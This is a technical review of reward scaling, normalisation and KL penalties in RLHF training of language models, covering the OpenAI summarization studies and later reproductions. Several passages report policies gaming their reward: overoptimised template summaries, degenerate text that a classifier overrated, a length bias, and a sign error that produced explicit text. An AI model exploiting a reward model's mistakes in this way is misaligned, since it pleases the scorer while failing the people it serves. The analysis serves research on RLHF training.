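Raising β along with the score, as in the last column, restores the balance between the score and the KL penalty but leaves the value function with the same large errors. The table's hundredfold increase assumes that the value function predicts zero. Stiennon and colleagues started their value function from the reward model's weights, so its first predictions would be on the old scale. If it predicted 0.5 for a summary that scores 0.6, the squared error would be 0.01. If the score were 6 and the prediction still 0.5, the squared error would be about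 30, or 3,000 times as large. Once the value function has adjusted to the new scale, its loss settles at roughly c² times the old level.

Large value errors do the most harm when the policy and value function share weights, because their gradients add up in the same network and the larger one dominates. Separate networks can still interfere with each other if their gradients are limited together. The standard code that Engstrom and colleagues studied limits the combined gradient of both networks to a length of 0.5. If the policy's gradient has a length of 0.3 and the value function's has a length of 0.4, their combined length is 0.5 and neither shrinks. If the value function's gradient grows to 4, the limit shrinks both by a factor of about eight, and the policy's gradient drops to about 0.04. Adam, the usual optimizer, offsets some of this by dividing each weight's gradient by its recent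 typical size. A constant factor therefore mostly cancels, and the shrinkage does the most damage when it varies from batch to batch.

### What advantage normalisation leaves unchanged

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation removes the overall factor of 10. It cannot restore the balance between the score and the KL penalty, because the two are already combined in one number. In this invented batch of four tokens, each advantage has one part from the score and one from the penalty.

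| Token | Part from the score | Part from the penalty | Normalised advantage, c = 1 | Normalised advantage, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.26 | +1.36 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.63 | +0.38 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| 4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.26 | −1.36 |

The advantages in the last two columns have the same spread, so the updates are about equally strong overall, but the advantages of tokens 2 and 3 have changed sign. At c = 1, PPO makes token 2 less likely because its KL penalty outweighs its reward, whereas at c = 10 PPO makes it more likely. A log of gradient sizes would look normal while the KL from the reference model climbed.

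### When the scores in a batch barely differ

Whitening scales the scores by c = 1/s_B, so the effective KL coefficient in the original units is β × s_B. This coefficient falls whenever a batch's scores move closer together. Whitening also enlarges the reward model's mistakes along with the real differences in quality. Suppose each score is the sum of a quality part and an unrelated error with a spread of 0.2, and β is 0.05.

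| Batch | Spread of quality | Total spread | Spread of the error after whitening | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, varied summaries | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.051 |
| A quarter of labels flipped, varied summaries | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.019 |
| Clean labels, nearly equal summaries | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.010 |

In the bottom row, error makes up 94% of the variance. Without whitening, the rewards would have had a fifth of their earlier spread, and PPO's updates would have shrunk as there was less left to learn. Whitening keeps the updates at full size, even though nearly all of that size now comes from error.

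The middle row combines noisy labels with reward scaling. The smaller scores that result from noisy labels would restrain the policy, but whitening removes this restraint by rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1. Any error that did not shrink along with the part of the score that reflects quality ends up two and a half times as large as with clean labels. Errors that recur across posts lead to overoptimization. Other errors push the policy in a different direction with each batch, which could raise KL without improving anything. Neither kind necessarily makes the losses explode, because whitened rewards are limited in size.

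Real batches contain many different posts, and the score offsets between posts make whitening amplify small differences less. If scores differ by about 2 from post to post, whitening divides them by at least 2, even when summaries of the same post score almost the same. The strength of the signal then depends partly on which posts share a batch.

### Groups of responses to one prompt

Methods such as GRPO lack that protection because they compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each prompt. Suppose four summaries of one post score 0.500, 0.503, 0.498 and 0.499. The standard deviation is 0.0019, and the normalised advantages are 0, +1.60, −1.07 and −0.53. Differences a thousand times larger would have produced the same advantages. Yet the highest and lowest scores are only 0.005 apart, so the reward model predicts that 50.1% of labelers would prefer the highest-scoring summary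 to the lowest-scoring one.

Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the group's standard deviation in GRPO gives more weight in the update to prompts whose responses earn similar rewards. Normalising across a whole batch doesn't have this effect, since every prompt shares the same divisor. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's mean and leaves out the division.

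Their argument concerns answers that a program marks right or wrong. For such rewards, dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight towards lopsided groups, but an evenly split group still produces the larger update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the whole update. With k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G−k))/G, and the update is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. Since σ is 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0.5 for an even split, the lopsided group's update is 66% as large as the even group's with the division and 44% as large without it. The effect is easy to overstate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the example of a 7–1 split and claims that GRPO's formula gives the most emphasis to prompts that are almost decided. In such a group, the lone wrong answer gets an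 advantage of −2.65, while each of the seven right ones gets 0.38.

With right-or-wrong rewards, σ in a group of eight is either zero, in which case the group provides no training signal, or at least 0.33. Reward-model scores have no such minimum, as the four summaries above show, so dividing by σ is riskier with a learned reward than with a program that checks answers.

Tests of the division have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores for faithfully expressing uncertainty by an average of 0.06. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO, which uses the division, made progress on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits it, stalled. Amplifying a rare answer is useful when a checker confirms that it is right, but a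 0.003 gap between a reward model's scores for two summaries may reflect only an odd word that the model memorised.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, argue for dividing by the spread of the whole batch, which typically holds a thousand or more responses. They warn that a group's spread can approach zero and make the advantage "explode". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also warns of unstable gradients. The normalised advantages can't grow without limit, because the numerator shrinks along with the spread. In a group of eight, none can exceed √7, or about 2.65. But a near-zero spread still makes the update too large relative to the evidence for it.

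Their method, also named REINFORCE++, has no value function. In its basic form, it samples one response per prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from the score and normalises the result across the batch:

$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\text{KL}_i, \qquad A'_t = \frac{A_t-\mu_A}{s_A}$$

The normalised reward includes the penalty, so when scores have a narrow spread, normalisation enlarges the score and the penalty by the same factor. Multiplying the raw score by 10 would still reduce the effective β tenfold.

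Hu and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 20,000 prompts and a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. GRPO, with four responses per prompt, raised the reward quickly, but its KL also rose quickly. REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily and with much less KL. On a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 and GRPO 46.8, with average response lengths of 832 and 860 tokens. Hu and colleagues interpreted GRPO's rising KL as a sign of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. The benchmark results give little support to that interpretation, since GRPO scored no worse than REINFORCE++. The two methods also differ in how many responses they sample and in how they apply the KL penalty, which standard GRPO adds as a separate loss outside the normalisation. As the spread of scores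 shrinks, the normalisation would therefore amplify the score but not the penalty, which alone could make KL rise faster.

A second version subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the batch's spread. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way to solve mathematics problems with Python tools averaged 24.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger comparison by another team, which found batch-level normalisation only slightly better than prompt-level normalisation.

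### Simulated robots: large gains from scaling

The strongest evidence for reward scaling comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy learns to move a jointed body. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine additions in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. They tested all 16 combinations of four of these: reward scaling by a running standard deviation, a limit on changes to the value function, a special initialisation of the networks, and a learning rate that falls during training. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents on each of two tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d. Reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate each made a clear difference, and PPO reached its highest rewards only with all three.

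These results appear as histograms, with no number for reward scaling alone. A second comparison has exact numbers, but only with all the additions on or all of them off.

| Task | PPO with the additions | PPO without them | PPO without its clipped objective, additions tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,371 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 831 |

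The additions raised the reward by 17% to 20%. The results in the last column also qualify the earlier evidence from Schulman and colleagues that PPO needs its clipped objective. With the additions tuned but no clipped objective, PPO scored higher than the bare version on all three tasks and about the same as the full version on Humanoid.

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, isolated reward scaling and found a much larger effect. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. PPO did just as well when they replaced the running standard deviation with a constant factor. The benefit therefore came from getting the rewards to a suitable size, which didn't require continual adjustment.

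Hsu and colleagues hypothesised that the constant brings rewards closer in scale to the value function's predictions, which start out small. To check, they plotted the normalised advantages from the first 100 training steps. Without scaling, the distributions were lumpy, as expected if raw rewards dominated them. Scaling smoothed them, and the change was greatest on the three tasks where scaling helped most. They noted that a better initialisation of the value function might have the same effect.

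The hypothesis could also explain why leaving out scaling hurt performance so much more in Hsu and colleagues' runs than leaving out every addition did in the earlier study. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rates for their bare version and settled on 0.0002 to 0.0004 for the value function, while Hsu and colleagues kept theirs at 0.00002. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate per step, however large the error, so a value function that must predict large numbers needs many more steps at the lower rate. Neither team tested this explanation.

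In Hsu and colleagues' runs, advantage normalisation raised the reward on some tasks and lowered it on others. The spread of the raw advantages fell quickly on some tasks and grew slowly on others, so dividing by it changed the effective step size differently from task to task.

### Language models: similar curves with and without scaling

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested reward scaling with the same running standard deviation on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model. The researchers initialized the value function from the reward model, trained mainly on a random subset of their Chinese prompts, and stopped each run once they could see how the settings compared. The training curves followed the same pattern with and without reward scaling, and the researchers concluded that PPO needed tighter constraints.

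Clipping had a clearer effect. They found that whitening the rewards and clipping them to a fixed range made training steadier than plain PPO. Clipping the advantages worked about as well. One of the ranges they used was ±0.3. If the whitened scores follow a bell curve, 76% of them fall outside that range, so most responses receive either −0.3 or +0.3 and the reward shows little more than whether a response is above or below average. A response that the reward model greatly overrates then gets no more reward than one that is slightly better than average.

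Even so, clipping only postponed the failure. In the run with a range of ±0.3, the KL and the other warning signs kept rising, and the researchers expected the run to fail in the same way if it continued. Wider ranges let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training, but people did not necessarily prefer the resulting responses. The failure the researchers were trying to prevent was mostly overoptimization. In their plain PPO run, the losses converged smoothly and the reward rose, but the responses grew longer and neither human judges nor GPT-4 saw a matching improvement.

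A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 gave more lasting stability. The final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips the rewards using the mean and variance of past batches, then adds the KL penalty. It also trains the value function before PPO begins. A run of 10,000 steps with this recipe stayed stable. The researchers advise against using every available operation at once, because clipping the advantages and clipping the value loss worked against each other.

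### Why the results can both be right

Rewards differ greatly in size between simulated robotics and summarization. A simulated robot that earns 3 points per step has a discounted return of about 300 at γ = 0.99, and its value function starts near zero. A summary gets a single score in log-odds, so a difference of 3 between two summaries means odds of 20 to 1 that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Dividing such scores by their standard deviation may change them very little. The running standard deviation also settles during training, and scaling then amounts to dividing by a constant.

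A value function copied from the reward model starts out on roughly the right scale, which removes the mismatch that Hsu and colleagues suspected. In the Chinese chat runs, copying it from the supervised model instead of the reward model affected only the early phase of training. Both versions converged to similar results, so training corrected any mismatch in scale.

The KL penalty accounts for another part of the difference. The robot experiments had no reference model and so no KL penalty. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested the penalty separately from reward scaling. Without a penalty, scaling changes only the overall size of the reward, and Adam largely cancels that change.

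The same researchers in effect tested the missing case when they varied the KL coefficient, β. Because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of score to coefficient, halving β has the same effect on it as doubling every score. Each reduction in the coefficient gave higher rewards and a policy further from the reference model. The researchers mention that Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw little effect from the penalty, whereas in their own runs they found 0.05 critical. Those two numbers are hard to compare without the spread of each reward model's scores, because a coefficient of 0.001 on scores with a spread of 0.02 is as strict as 0.05 on scores with a spread of 1.

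## OpenAI's summarization experiments of 2019 and 2020

Researchers at OpenAI trained summarization policies with PPO in 2019 and again in 2020. In 2019, labelers agreed with the researchers not much more often than chance, and the researchers rescaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1. In 2020, agreement was much higher, and they did not rescale the scores. If contradictory labels were enough to make PPO diverge, the 2019 runs would be more likely to show it.

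### Twenty reward models in one run

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it on two style tasks (continuing a passage of fiction in a happy or a vividly descriptive way) and two summarization tasks (Reddit posts, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail). Labelers working through the company Scale AI saw four outputs for the same prompt and picked the best. The loss for one such choice is

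$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where $y_b$ is the output that the labeler picked. With two outputs instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

In the main summarization runs, people labeled while PPO was training. Before PPO could generate its n-th summary, the system needed l(n) labels:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

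Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before PPO starts, $N$ is the final total (15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 for summarization), and $N_\pi$ is the 2 million summaries that PPO generates in a run. Under this schedule, three quarters of the additional labels are due by the halfway point of the run. If the labelers fell behind, PPO was paused until they caught up. The researchers trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during the run, each time starting from the original language model with a new random output layer.

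Each retraining could have changed the average and spread of the scores, and PPO would then have faced a sudden jump in its reward. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues normalised every reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs from the original language model. Huang and colleagues, who went through the released code in 2023, found that it does this with a gain g and a bias b:

$$r' = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = -g\,\mu_D$$

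Here μ_D and σ_D are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores on those outputs. The code sets g and b both before and after training the reward model. They stay constant between retrainings, so this step doesn't amplify small differences when a batch happens to contain similar summaries.

However, normalizing the scores also cancels a side effect of label noise. Noise shrinks the gaps between scores, which would otherwise restrain the policy. If noise halves the spread of the scores, g doubles and PPO gets a full-strength reward again. The cancellation is only approximate, because σ_D also includes differences between posts.

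During PPO, the code rescales the rewards again. After subtracting the KL penalty, it divides the per-token rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation but leaves their mean unchanged. In the style tasks, every response had 24 tokens and only the last one received the score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the penalties are tiny, the standard deviation over all tokens is about 1/√24, or 0.2, so this step multiplies the rewards by almost five. The balance between score and penalty stays the same. The code also whitens the advantages afterwards, so the extra factor mostly affects the value function's targets.

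### Holding the KL at a target

Runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, including the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL (6 for descriptive text, 10 for happy text) and let the coefficient adjust after every batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

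If the target is 6 and the KL reaches 12, the relative error is 1, clipping cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 batches to double, which is less than 2% of a run. The controller therefore avoids sudden changes in the reward, but it reacts too slowly to stop a policy that moves a long way within a few batches. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the style tasks, the KL reached 17.5 in one seed, against a target of 6, with a software library whose version of the Adam optimizer takes larger steps early in training. The spikes were smaller with a version of Adam that matched OpenAI's, so the labels did not cause the difference.

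Over a long run, the controller also cancels the effect of reward scaling. If every score doubles, the policy moves further from the reference model, the KL exceeds its target, and β rises until it has doubled too. The summarization runs used fixed coefficients, 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles, so the balance between score and penalty in those runs depended on how the scores were normalised.

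In 2019 the policy and the value function also shared one network, a design that the 2020 study dropped. The value function's output layer started with all its weights at zero, so it first predicted a reward of 0 for every text. Normalisation had brought the average score of the original model's outputs close to 0, so these predictions were roughly right on average.

The researchers kept the reward model separate from the policy after trying several times to combine the two. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million generated texts for the policy, so they had to reuse the labels many times to keep a shared network good at both tasks. The network then overfitted the labels.

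### Labelers who rewarded copying

On Reddit posts, two labelers picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%, compared with 25% expected by chance. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, which looks like a mix-up with the appendix's row for agreement between labelers.

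The policy trained on 60,000 labels became what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, choosing which ones to copy and skipping greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 96% of the time, but they preferred a post's first three sentences to the policy's summary 55% of the time.

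One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. OpenAI instructed labelers to penalize made-up information and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate ones from the copying policy and 8 from a supervised model that paraphrased. But accuracy does not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to the posters' own summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, labelers wanted to finish quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied.

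The agreement rates weakly support that account. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed more with one another (46%) than with the researchers (38%), as expected if they shared a shortcut. On happy continuations, where copying doesn't help, they agreed less with one another (38%) than with the researchers (44%). The researchers' figures have a margin of error of 5 points, so neither difference is certain.

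Collecting labels during training made poor labelling harder to catch. Scale AI tested its workers by mixing the real questions with others whose answers trusted labelers had already agreed on. These test questions used outputs from the original model, so workers could tell them apart from real questions once the policy had changed. By the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

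The labeling errors here were systematic, and PPO optimized the resulting reward without difficulty. The policy learned what the labelers rewarded and won their comparisons by wide margins. The starting model also affected the outcome. When the researchers started PPO from a supervised model, the policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts, but just 11 of 30 summaries were accurate.

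### Two failures without any disputed labels

Ziegler and colleagues also ran a simulated version of the sentiment task. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to predict whether a text was positive and used the classifier's log-odds as the true reward. A simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the highest true reward, so its choices were consistent. When the reward model was trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the resulting policy was nearly as good as one trained on the true reward.

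When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the policy collapsed into degenerate text. It continued passages from quite different stories with the same phrase, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus only changed the gibberish. The collapse involved no disagreement between labelers. PPO had found text that the classifier overrated, and nothing kept the policy close to ordinary English.

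The other failure came from a programming error. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward during a sentiment run. The researchers say that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Writing k for the log ratio between policy and reference model, the arithmetic was presumably

$$r - \beta k \;\longrightarrow\; -(r - \beta k) = -r + \beta k \;\longrightarrow\; -r - \beta k$$

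The middle expression rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. The last one rewards it for writing the worst possible text while staying close to natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

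For pairwise labels, reversing the score has the same effect as reversing every label. The reward in this run was therefore about as wrong as a reward can be, yet PPO optimised it without apparent trouble until the end. Evidently, a reward can contradict people's wishes without destabilising the algorithm. However, this was a single accident with no published training curves, and a perfectly reversed reward is at least consistent.

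### Better labels in 2020

To get labels that matched their own judgement, Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting them during training. Instead, they sent out large batches of comparisons and retrained the models on everything collected so far. They recruited labelers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them on examples with feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. They paid them by the hour, which reduced the incentive to hurry. Labelers also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading it.

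The raw agreement rates of the two studies are not comparable, because picking the best of four is harder than picking the better of two. Rescaling each rate so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 roughly corrects for this.

| Who judged | 2019, best of four | Corrected for chance | 2020, better of two | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 46% ± 2% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
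| A labeler and a researcher | 38% ± 5% | 0.17 | 77% ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5% | 0.48 | 73% ± 4% | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with one another about as well in both years, so the task had probably not become much easier. Labelers' agreement with researchers tripled on this scale. The 2020 figures slightly overstate agreement because they leave out comparisons in which either person expressed indifference. Oddly, they also show labelers agreeing with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the difference of 4 points is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5.

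The 77% applies to pairs of summaries from one supervised model. Over the whole set of training comparisons, the researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them 73% ± 3% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. For pairs that enough people had judged, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

That rise says something about the kind of disagreement involved. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each judge independently finds it with probability p. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

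$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.83$$

A majority of three such labelers is right 92% of the time and should agree with an equally reliable researcher in 78% of cases, close to the observed 77%. If everyone instead agreed on 44% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two judges would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority of three would agree with a researcher no more often than a single labeler does. The data look more like the first case.

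On that simple model, about 17% of the labels are wrong. A "wrong" label may still only reflect a minority preference, since the numbers would be the same if 83% of people preferred one summary. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that many disagreements were more than fixed differences in taste.

### Harder pairs in later rounds

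As the policies improved, labelers had to choose between two fairly good summaries. They agreed with each other 70.8% ± 2.6% of the time when comparing two samples from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, and 60.4% ± 5.9% of the time when comparing two from the human-feedback policy of the same size. Each margin is one standard error, so a 95% interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 72% and just includes the 50% expected by chance. The difference of 10.4 points has a standard error of about 6.4, so the true difference could be zero.

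The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model provides firmer evidence because it made many more of these comparisons. Its agreement with labelers fell from 69.7% ± 1.1% on supervised samples to 62.3% ± 2.1% on samples from the policy, a drop of about three standard errors. The 1.3-billion and 6.7-billion-parameter reward models also agreed less with each other on the policy's samples, making the same choice on 71.4% of those pairs, compared with 78.8% of the supervised pairs.

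If two labelers agree with probability a, the number of labels needed to establish which of two summaries is better, at a given level of confidence, is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1). A drop in agreement from 70.8% to 60.4% therefore doubles the number of labels needed. Because the 60.4% figure is uncertain, the true factor could easily be anywhere between 1.3 and 4.6.

Pairs of summaries from the same PPO policy are hard to judge, and they made up a good part of the final dataset. Between the third and fourth versions of their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues added about 17,600 comparisons, and roughly half were of this kind. Such pairs train the reward model on the kind of text it will score during PPO, which comparisons of supervised summaries don't. There is no sign that the extra disagreement destabilized the next PPO run. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the 1.3-billion-parameter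 policy ended at a KL of 19.0 when trained against the third reward model and 18.0 when trained against the fourth.

### Throwing out doubtful labels did not help

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether removing the least reliable labels would improve the reward model, as it should have if inconsistent labels were holding the model back. They found that filtering "generally hurt reward model accuracy". For each labeler, they used confidence ratings to set a threshold above which they expected the labeler's choices to match their own 80% of the time. Labels below the threshold were less useful for training than those above it, but leaving them out still made the reward model less accurate. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

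Part of the reason may be the amount of data. In a separate test with between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, doubling the amount of data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Discarding half the labels would therefore lower accuracy by about 1.1 points before any benefit from cleaner data. If the total number of labels is fixed, collecting three per pair leaves a third as many pairs, which would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points before any benefit from the more reliable labels.

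Filtering also tends to remove pairs of nearly equal summaries, such as the disputed wedding-dress pair, because people are least confident about those. The reward model then trains mostly on clear wins and has fewer examples from which to learn that some gaps in reward should be small. This is only a possible explanation, as the researchers don't offer one.

The finding is limited evidence against the idea that cleaner labels are always better. The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy but did not run PPO on filtered and unfiltered versions to compare the policies. Their labels were also fairly good to begin with. In 2019, many labelers may have followed the same shortcut, so there was more to gain from identifying them.

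### Choices that kept the runs steady

Several technical settings changed along with the labels.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for PPO | GPT-2, mostly without supervised summarization training | Model already trained on Reddit summaries |
| Reward model scores | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs | Posters' summaries average 0, spread unchanged |
| KL coefficient for Reddit posts | 0.03, fixed | 0.05, fixed |
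| Value function | Shares a network with the policy | Separate network, starts as a copy of the reward model |
| Reward model during PPO | Retrained 19 times in the main runs | Fixed |
| Texts generated in a PPO run | 2 million | 1 million |

In 2020 the scores stayed in log-odds, so a reward model with low confidence would have produced a weaker reward. Standardising the spread of the scores was also less necessary, because the reward model was fixed and PPO never had to switch to a different set of scores mid-run.

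Stiennon and colleagues found that reward models varied from one training run to the next, depending on the order of the data and the random starting weights of the output layer. They therefore trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 random seeds, after trying at least seven learning rates, and chose the one that did best on validation comparisons for use in PPO. They kept doubtful labels in the training data but used only labels in which the labelers had been confident to make this choice.

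The researchers compared the separate value function with a single network shared between policy and value function, the design used in 2019. The separate version reached a clearly higher reward, but it needs more memory because a PPO run then has to hold another full-sized network. The published comparison includes reward-model scores but no human judgements, so it shows that PPO optimised better, not that the summaries were better. The researchers do not describe the shared version as diverging.

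The team stored the weights of nearly all its models as 32-bit numbers because it had found that reinforcement learning worked better with them than with 16-bit numbers, which would have halved the memory needed. PPO makes many small updates, and with 16 bits some of them can be lost to rounding. This is the closest the 2020 study comes to describing a numerical problem in PPO, and it is unrelated to preferences.

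### Optimising too hard

Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overoptimized policies against the third version of their reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about three quarters of the data used for the final version. For each policy, they plotted against KL both the share of its summaries that labelers preferred to the posters' own and the share that the reward model predicted. The posters' summaries have an average score of 0, so a policy whose summaries average 1 should win roughly 73% of the time.

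Three of the policies also supplied training data for the next reward model, and their settings show how sensitive the KL divergence is to the coefficient.

| KL coefficient β | KL from the reference model | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

Halving β multiplied the KL by five. Doubling every score at a fixed β could plausibly do the same, even with the same labels. These are single runs, but they suggest that a modest change in the size of the scores can greatly change the KL when β stays fixed.

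The predicted share of wins kept rising with the KL, but the actual share peaked and then declined, so score and preference became anti-correlated. At the high end, the policy with a KL of 250 used nearly the same template for every post. Its summaries mentioned a reasonable compromise, added three question marks, listed some negative effects and ended with a plea such as "pls halp". The form was close to a collapse, but the policy still adapted the template to each post and usually conveyed the rough gist.

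Tests of the final reward models suggest a possible source of such a template. The researchers took posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. More than half of the training posts came from a relationships forum, where people usually do want advice and a summary that omits the question is worse. Even if labelers agreed perfectly on those posts, the reward model could still learn to favor pleas for help in general. These tests used a later reward model than the one behind the strange summaries, so the link is likely but unproven.

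The reward models also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. Part of this bias carried over to the final policies. After the researchers corrected for length, the share of the policies' summaries that people preferred to the posters' own fell by about 5 points, to around 65% for the larger policy.

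### Decline without PPO and without labels

Stiennon and colleagues also optimised their rewards in a way that involves no reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them all, and only the highest-scoring one counts. No network changes during this procedure, so nothing can diverge. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes no difference either, because the same summary still comes first. The KL of the selected summaries from the supervised model follows from N alone:

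$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 512, the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the supervised model is 5.2 nats. Best-of-N policies stayed closer to the supervised model than PPO policies with the same average reward, but labelers judged the summaries of both to be of similar quality. Summary quality at a given reward therefore seems to depend mainly on the reward model, and much less on whether PPO or best-of-N selection raised the reward.

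The researchers ran the same procedure, with N up to 2,048, on ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE uses no preference labels, so there is no disagreement between labelers. As N grew, quality still rose and then fell, peaking earlier and lower than with the learned reward models. Overoptimization can therefore occur without inconsistent labels or badly scaled rewards, though either could make it worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still describes it as common when reinforcement learning optimizes a language model against a scoring function.

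### What the two studies held constant

Neither study reports a numerical failure of PPO, such as an exploding loss or an undefined value. Published papers seldom list every failed run, so this is weak evidence that none occurred. The failures they do describe are the gibberish without a KL penalty, the sign error, the copying and the overoptimised summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also saw large differences between runs. Labelers preferred their Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and a policy for descriptive text trained on 2,500 labels did badly, which they believed was due to randomness in reinforcement learning. They could not afford to repeat many runs with human labels to check this.

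No experiment in either paper varied label noise while keeping everything else the same. The 2019 study varied the number of labels and when they were collected. The 2020 study varied the number of labels, the size of the reward model and the KL coefficient, and its filtering experiments changed the quality and quantity of labels together. Comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of better labels in the second, because the starting model, its size, the value function and the scaling of the reward also changed. For instance, the reduction in copying may be due more to the supervised starting point than to the labels, since starting from a supervised model had already cut copying from 71% to 6% in 2019.

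In the simulated sentiment task, the researchers left the simulated labeler's error rate at zero. This task would have been the simplest place to test directly how label errors affect PPO, because they knew the true reward and controlled every choice the labeler made. They could have reversed 10% or 30% of those choices and observed the effect on PPO.

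## Two open reproductions: trlX and the Pythia replication

OpenAI published its comparisons of Reddit summaries, and other teams have since used them to rebuild the pipeline with openly available models. The training file they use holds 92,858 comparisons, and any difference between two runs on it must come from something other than the labels.

### Subtracting the human summary's score

A group named CarperAI built trlX, an open-source library for RLHF, and used it to train GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on the Reddit task. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from early 2023, walks through the code. It warns that the raw scores have high variance. As a remedy, the code scores the policy's summary, scores the human summary of the same post, and gives PPO the difference:

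$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

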